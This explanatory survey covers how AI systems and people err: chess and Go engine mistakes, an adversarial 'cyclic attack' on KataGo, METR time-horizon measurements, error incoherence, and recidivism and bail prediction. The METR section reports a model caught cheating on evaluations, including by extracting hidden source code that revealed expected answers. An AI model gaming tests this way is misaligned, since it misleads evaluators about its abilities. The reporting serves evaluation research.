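Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, on almost all positions with three or four pieces in which a mistake was possible. They compared an early network, after only 60 updates from random play, with the strongest of its series up to May 2021. Each network played once by policy alone and once with a search of 400 simulations per move. Adding up their results for the 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these error rates:

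| | Policy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Training and search each removed most of the mistakes. Together they left 714, or about one in every 29,000 positions. In positions with three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it.

In one position, a queen move to g1 wins and a queen move to a1 only draws. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7 per cent against 9.7. But the value output was much higher after the winning move, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations. In another position, the policy and value outputs both favoured a king move that throws away the win, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to find a better move. Search can also replace a good move with a worse one. In a third position, the policy's first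 choice was right, but an inaccurate value estimate led the search to a drawing move, and the search returned to the right move only after more than 2,000 simulations.

A bad policy can make even a huge search fail. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. It devoted 92.5 per cent of the search to a single wrong move, partly because the policy gave that move twice the probability of the right one.

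The evidence on whether engines and people make mistakes in the same positions is indirect, because Anderson and colleagues tested only people and Haque and colleagues tested only engines. The best predictor of human mistakes was the share of immediately available moves that were bad. Haque and colleagues compared Leela's mistakes with the number of moves needed to win or, in drawn positions, the number the opponent would need to win after a mistake. Without search, Leela made more mistakes when that number was one that few positions share. This suggests it had too little practice with such positions, although nobody counted how often they came up in training. With search, it made mistakes only when the win was many moves away. A position with one good move among twenty is dangerous for a person, but it may be easy for Leela if the consequences appear within a few moves.

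Even with unlimited practice, a program may not learn to play a solved game perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take bites from a chocolate bar and lose if they take the poisoned square. The programs played strongly but did not routinely play perfectly. Extra training signals brought them substantially closer, especially in Chomp, so the standard training signals, rather than the amount of practice, were probably part of the reason they fell short.

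### A winning move found and then dropped

A network can also favour the right move partway through its calculation and then choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a newer Leela network that processes each position in 15 layers. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Without search, the full network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 puzzles with one clearly winning line. In many of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had favoured the solution. The researchers collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles for closer study.

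In one chess position, the player can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture that gives check. The network assigned the capture a probability of 88 per cent after the thirteenth layer, 31 per cent after the next and 6 per cent in the final output, which favoured a quiet queen retreat. Yet its value output, applied to the position after each move, gave a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the capture and 0.3 per cent after the retreat.

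Sandmann and colleagues attribute such failures to a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers also gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king. When the researchers changed the network's internal activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the best setting, the network solved 519 more of the original 10,000 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

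It is less certain that the network found these solutions by looking ahead. In the example, the winning capture already had a probability of 46 per cent after the first layer, where a simple bias towards captures is a more likely explanation. To test for look-ahead, the researchers cut a single internal link that carries information about the player's next move back to the current one. This reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. They also tested forgotten puzzles in which the right move still ranked first one layer before the end and other tests had found signs of look-ahead. In 30 per cent of these, cutting the link meant that the right move no longer ranked first. Look-ahead therefore contributed to some of the solutions, but other cues may have supported many of them.

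Changing the network's activity also let it solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore lost answers. A preference for safety is sensible in ordinary games, but puzzles are unusual because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The search that Leela uses in training picked the right move in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so training would have taught the network the right answers if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

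### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some Go endgames divide into separate regions, and a program can solve these exactly by analysing each region and combining the results. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In 120 positions that White can win by half a point, the solver won every game as White against KataGo. When KataGo played White with a small search, it won 109 and lost 11.

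Longer searches helped much less than in the chess endgames. In one position with a single winning move, KataGo searched up to 200,000 positions without finding it, and kept switching between three losing moves. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, when the right figure was 100. These were composed problems with tiny margins, so they are weak evidence of how often KataGo makes mistakes in normal games.

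Researchers found a more serious weakness when they trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. An early attack exploited a programming oversight that let KataGo pass when it was far ahead, even where passing lost the game at once. That was easy to fix, but a later attack, called the cyclic attack, was harder to fix. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then gradually surrounds it. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it.

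Tony Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that their attacking programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. These programs did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Human experts also learned to use the method without a computer's help, and it worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo's record against strong players did little to reveal this weakness. Strong opponents seldom play this way, and neither does a program practising against itself, so such positions can remain almost untested after millions of games. A rating measures average results against the opponents a program has met, but someone who wants to beat the program can look for its worst positions and steer the game towards them.

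Defences have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same cyclic method. Defence should be relatively easy in Go, because the rules are fixed and defenders can generate unlimited examples of each attack.

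### When the best choice depends on other people

In chess, a winning move wins whatever the opponent does. In many other games, the best choice depends on what the other players do, so a policy that is right against perfect reasoners can lose against people.

Suppose a large group of people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else works that out, the best guess is 22, and then 15, and so on. Everyone choosing zero is the only outcome in which nobody has a reason to change. But when the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in the 1990s, first guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 24. A player who stopped after two steps, at 22, would have done better than one who reasoned all the way to zero.

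In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues had language models play number-guessing games. Most of the models chose lower numbers than people had in the original experiments. A guess can be too low to win, so a model that assumes its opponents reason as far as it does can lose to them. The models adjusted their guesses when the researchers described more or less sophisticated opponents, which suggests that users can reduce the problem by telling the model who is playing.

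With only two players, however, zero is the best choice against anyone, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. The models still failed to adopt this simple strategy, even though they could reason further than people in another version of the game.

In a matrix game, a small table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Elif Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on such games in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025). In one game, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options, like friends who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a film or a football match. People often take turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 failed to follow a partner who alternated, but did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move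 before making its own.

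## Long tasks made of many steps

One bad move can lose a chess game after forty good ones. A single mistake can also ruin many longer jobs, such as moving a company's accounts to new software, so a system that rarely errs at any one step can still often fail at the whole task.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a code editor, has to complete n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake. Then

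P(success) = p^n

If p, the chance of success at each step, is 0.99, the chance of completing the whole task falls to 80 per cent after about 22 steps and to 50 per cent after about 69. The second step count is about 3.1 times the first, and this ratio is the same for any p close to 1.

A small increase in p, from 0.99 to 0.999, moves the 50 per cent point from 69 steps to 693. If p stays at 0.99 but the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, the 50 per cent point doubles to about 138 steps.

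In practice, p may change as the task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and had them keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy per step fell over time, partly because the models made more mistakes once the record of their earlier answers contained some. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

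### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are hard to count in real work, because writing a piece of software could count as one step or fifty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it uses estimates. It then runs each agent about six times on every task, scores the results automatically, and fits a curve:

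P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls with length.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR times people who are new to each project, so someone who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

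### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. This is the p^n model with minutes as steps. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life. The 80 per cent horizon should be about a third as long, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth.

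Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. He considered this close enough to 3.1, given the noise. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found ratios of 4 to 6 across models.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits a constant failure rate much worse. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. A constant failure rate would put the 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes.

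Differences between tasks of the same length could explain the gap. Suppose that, at each task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80 per cent on tasks of about 22 minutes, because it fails many of the hard ones. The rate doesn't fall to 50 per cent until tasks take about 2 hours 20 minutes, because the agent still completes nearly all the easy ones. The second length is 6.5 times the first, even though the failure rate is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

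In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is therefore a poor predictor of its success on any particular task, which it may complete every time or never.

Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early steps are the riskiest. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, after Fergus Hamilton fitted declining failure rates to the data. Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fitted curves could reflect either a declining failure rate or a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and proposes a test using repeated runs.

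If a task has a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed at it twice as to succeed once at a similar task twice as long. This is true of easy and hard tasks, and so of any mixture of them that stays the same at every length. The length at which an agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should then be half its ordinary horizon, or less than half if failure rates decline within tasks. In Zhao's estimates for the strongest models, this length was typically shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 1.3 on METR's older tasks and 1.4 on the newer ones.

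Taken at face value, this means failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, as it did in the running totals. But the evidence for a rising failure rate is tentative. Runs launched together may share faults, which would make them agree too often. When Zhao used only the newer tasks with measured human times, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten strongest models. Nobody ran the same task at several lengths, so longer tasks may instead be harder for agents than their human times suggest.

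People's success also falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50 per cent at an hour and a half and still above 20 per cent at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4 per cent at 12 hours (Ord's paper gives 6.25 per cent, the figure for 6 hours). People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the data also combine people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve as a mixture of tasks does.

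### Where time horizons stand

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for a model released soon afterwards.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
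| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four figures predate a correction METR made in March. In the January data, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

The intervals widen because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate would fall to 50 per cent lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

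Cheating is a further problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. According to METR (2026), the horizon is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The model could perhaps have completed some of the tasks without cheating, so even the 11-hour estimate may understate what it can do.

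METR released a new version in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

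### Shorter horizons in real research

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but much ordinary work has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in a November 2026 update, estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

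In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that the 80 per cent horizon is only about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the success rate upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate from similar Google data is about nine minutes. Forecasts that convert general benchmark scores into METR horizons give figures 33 and 41 times as long.

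The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability because its two sides measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert could be up to ten times faster. Naam's multiples also use extrapolated horizons. METR's measured 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure.

Even so, a four-hour horizon greatly overstates how well an agent would do on a real team's work. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

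OpenAI's data also show rapid progress, with the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months. They are weaker evidence about the exact horizon, because OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take people and its researchers chose which tasks to delegate.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An agent that often fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They split a model's error on each question into two parts and then added up the results:

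error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Variance here is the scatter between one model's repeated answers to a question, not between training samples as in the bakery example.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options many times. In the squared-error version of the measure, each wrong answer has an error of 2, with 1 for missing the right option and 1 for choosing a wrong one. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an average error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. Another model is right 70 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options. Its average error is 0.6, of which 0.12 is bias and 0.48 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 80 per cent. The second model is far more accurate, so high error-incoherence is not necessarily a bad sign.

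Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in real software and the researchers record which automatic checks the repaired code passes
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

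They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For most multiple-choice results, they used a version of the measure based on the logarithms of the model's stated probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were still much more incoherent, though about as accurate.

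This does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer when it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where bias fell faster than variance, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Faulty answer keys may contribute to the pattern on easy questions, since a good model will give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong.

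In an artificial task, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but again their systematic error (bias) fell faster with size than their inconsistency (variance).

The researchers also tried ensembling, which means averaging several answers. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. In the four-option example, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12, and the total error from 0.6 to 0.24. An agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

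Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this forecast is limited. All the models date from 2025, and the trend with model size on hard questions is the noisiest of their main results. They can measure bias only where the target is known, so the method can't assess open-ended work. They believe their tasks rewarded the right goal, and they expect bias to dominate if training rewards the wrong one.

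METR's GPT-5 results show how much the answer depends on what counts as the same failure. Suppose we score each run only as a success or a failure, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third. Two-thirds of its failures then come from tasks it never completes, and error-incoherence is only about 17 per cent. This does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, because GPT-5 may well have failed those tasks in a different way each time. But rerunning a failed agent only helps if it eventually succeeds, and GPT-5 never succeeded on those tasks.

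### Did reasoning models collapse on long puzzles?

Researchers can make a puzzle longer without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles but not on the smallest ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

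Accumulating errors could produce much of this collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, will solve 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles, 8 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. But accumulating errors cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk puzzle yet went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few river-crossing examples of that size in training.

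Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test itself caused some of the failures. Some models stopped listing moves because the answer was getting too long, and some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models did well.

The output limit is only a partial explanation. At roughly ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise, so a model's success at it is weak evidence that the model can carry out the moves.

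A replication later in 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supported both sides. It used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs of travellers. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then used a different method to complete a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. To have even a 50 per cent chance of doing this, a system must average no more than about one error in every 1.5 million moves. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, choose one move at a time. For each move, the software queried the model repeatedly until one answer was far enough ahead of the others.

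The experiment shows that errors need not accumulate when a task divides into small steps and the system can check each one before going on. Most research and office work is much harder to divide this way. The prompts also contained the strategy, so the experiment does not show that the model could have found it.

### When easy tasks are not easy for machines

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that models up to GPT-4 could manage difficult tasks and still fail at easy ones. Both p^n and the time horizon suggest instead that a system that manages long, difficult tasks should be reliable on short, easy ones. Zhou's team tested several model families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and compared the results with how hard people expected each question to be.

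The models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. The newer models had improved mainly on hard questions. They also declined to answer less often than older models and gave more wrong answers instead, which people checking the answers often accepted as correct.

Newer models still perform unevenly. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that required certain kinds of specialised code. GPT-6 Astra also fell well short of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

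These results show that how hard a task is for people is still an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. None of these results repeats the 2024 test, so they don't show how often current models fail at simple sums or anagrams.

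## Predictions about people, compared with judges and doctors

Predictions about people tend to have a high Bayes error, meaning that even a forecaster who makes perfect use of the available facts will often be wrong. Someone predicting a nine-year-old's school grades at fifteen cannot examine most of the causes, because many have not happened yet. The child may change schools, fall ill or make a friend who likes mathematics. In software, by contrast, an engineer can usually find a fault by examining the code.

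### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how accurate such predictions can be. They used data from a study that followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children, and visited homes to test and measure the children. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family.

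The organisers also released six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. Two concerned the child's grades and "grit", or perseverance. The others were the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams of researchers had to predict the same outcomes for the remaining families, and 160 teams made valid submissions. The organisers scored each one on families whose outcomes no team had seen:

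R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it is when predicting the average every time.

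A regression with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions and better than many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a similar one, when the child was nine.

The teams used a variety of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also failed on the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades, so combining the submissions helped little. The limit probably lay in the data, because if the methods had been the main problem, some teams should have succeeded where others failed.

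A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, particularly for rare events. Suppose a tenth of families have a 30 per cent risk of eviction and the rest have a 4 per cent risk. A forecaster who knows every family's risk exactly gets an R² of only about 0.10, because most high-risk families keep their homes. But a charity that can help a tenth of families would reach about 45 per cent of those facing eviction by using the forecast, compared with 10 per cent by choosing at random.

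Salganik and colleagues also caution that they studied six outcomes in a single dataset, which left out genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. Other outcomes, or the same ones over shorter periods, may be easier to predict.

### Unmeasured causes and small samples

Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed members of 40 families from the same study to find out what the data had missed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separates irreducible error, which corresponds to the noise in the bakery example, from learning error, which corresponds to the bias and variance.

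Irreducible error comes from differences between families that look the same in the data. Some causes arise after the data end, such as a parent's death during the child's teens. Lundberg told Nautilus that no computational method can improve the prediction in such cases. Other causes, perhaps a helpful neighbour, were already present but the survey did not record them.

Learning error arises when an algorithm has too few examples to work out how the recorded variables relate to the outcome. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from, or one for every six variables. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so nearly every family in such a dataset has a unique set of answers. Adding families would reduce the learning error, while adding questions might reduce the irreducible error but would also leave the algorithm with more relationships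 to learn from the same number of families.

Interviews with 40 families can show that such causes exist, but not how much of the total error each of them produces.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

Many US courts use predictions about defendants when deciding whom to release. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending, with 400 people recruited online. The recruits read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time.

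A formula with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, also did about as well as COMPAS, which collected 137. The company behind COMPAS replied that its risk score uses only six of those features. That makes the comparison less striking, but COMPAS was still more complicated and predicted little or no better.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They argued, however, that the conditions had favoured people. Participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, whereas a judge may never find out. And nearly half of the defendants had a new arrest, so overestimating the risk cost participants little. Lin and colleagues therefore also tried the experiment without feedback, and with arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer:

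| Share of predictions that were right | New arrest for any crime (48% of defendants) | New arrest for violent crime (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting no new arrest for anyone | 52% | 89% |

The researchers repeatedly told participants how rare violent rearrest was, but those without feedback still greatly overestimated how common it was. Many students in the bingo-cage experiments similarly neglected base rates. Feedback corrected much of the overestimation, although the figures for participants who received it cover only the last 10 of each person's 50 guesses.

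A rule that always predicts "no new arrest" does equally well, so the 89 per cent is not evidence of skill. A better test is whether a forecaster can rank defendants by risk. In another dataset, where 9 per cent of people returned to prison, participants saw 15 facts about each person instead of five. The half they rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. The figure was 74 per cent for LSI-R, an existing risk-assessment tool, and 80 per cent for a regression. When people and algorithms both had only the five most useful facts, they ranked defendants about equally well, and the extra facts improved the regression's rankings but not people's.

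These participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well judges predict. But it shows that the choice of test conditions can easily produce a tie.

COMPAS's mistakes also affect Black and white defendants differently. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes a 2016 analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly scored as higher risk.

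Such a gap can arise even if a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that, whatever their race, 60 per cent of people with a high score are arrested again, as are 20 per cent of people with a low score. Half of the people in one group have high scores, compared with a fifth in another. Among people who are not arrested again, 33 per cent of the first group and 11 per cent of the second had high scores. An imperfect score cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates in two groups whose arrest rates differ.

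The arrest rates may also mislead. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. A program trained on arrests will then overestimate how much crime those residents commit, and a test that uses arrests as the right answer won't detect the mistake.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Another gap in court records makes it hard to compare an algorithm with a judge. The records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have.

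Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the records. A judge jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 6 miss their court date. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10 per cent. But the judge may have jailed those who seemed evasive at the hearing, which isn't recorded. If 16 of the 40 would have missed court, the true rate is 22 per cent. The records alone establish only that the rate is between 6 per cent, if all 40 would have appeared, and 46 per cent, if none would have.

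Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It also affects medicine, because test results exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. An algorithm may look better than the doctor because nobody can check its predictions for the patients the doctor didn't test.

### Comparing an algorithm with bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reduced this problem by using differences between judges. Its data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The court's schedule largely determined which judge heard a case, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

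Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80, and 14 of them miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and simulate jailing the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest. They know whether each of the remaining 80 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all. If only 12 did, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judge while releasing the same number of people.

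Keeping the number of releases equal matters because a lenient judge will usually have more missed court dates even if she predicts perfectly. But the method can test only the algorithm's decisions to jail people the lenient judge released, not decisions to release people she jailed.

In comparisons of this kind, the algorithm did better than the stricter judges. A broader simulation suggested that it could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. These figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved roughly like released ones with similar records, but the researchers still found gains when they allowed for substantial differences. Judges also released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those they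 released missed court, a result that does not depend on this assumption.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm does not score. A judge might release a risky defendant because he would lose his job in jail or leave his children without a parent. Kleinberg and colleagues note that New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of missing court. They also found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, as well as racial disparities in jailing. These findings answer the objection for crime and racial disparities, but not for a defendant's job or children. Even a missed court date is an imperfect measure of flight, because some people forget the date.

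### Testing whether judges misjudge risk

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) tests whether any stable preference, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain a judge's decisions, so it doesn't have to assume what her aims are. This resembles testing whether a shopper's choices are consistent, except that it also checks the judge's beliefs against actual outcomes.

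A judge with accurate beliefs releases defendants whose risk is below some limit and jails those above it. The limit depends on how bad she thinks a missed court date is compared with jailing someone unnecessarily. If she applies the same limit to young and old defendants, the young ones she releases cannot be riskier on average than the old ones she jails.

Suppose 35 per cent of the young defendants a judge releases miss court. Of every 100 older defendants, she releases 60, and 5 of them miss court. A more lenient colleague releases 90 of every 100 similar older defendants, and again 5 miss court. If all 10 whom the colleague jailed would also have missed court, the total would be 15 in 100. Five of those 15 are among the defendants the first judge released, so at most 10 of the 40 she jailed, or 25 per cent, would have missed court. No single limit on risk can explain why she jailed those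 40 and released the riskier young defendants.

Rambachan applies such tests to New York judges and estimates that at least 20 per cent make systematic mistakes about risk. These judges treat defendants with predictably low and predictably high risk too similarly. The true share could be larger, because a judge can be wrong about risk without the tests detecting a contradiction.

To use the test, a researcher has to assume that some characteristic predicts risk without changing what the judge wants. If the judge thinks jail does more harm to young people, she may deliberately accept a higher risk for them, and the contradiction in the example disappears.

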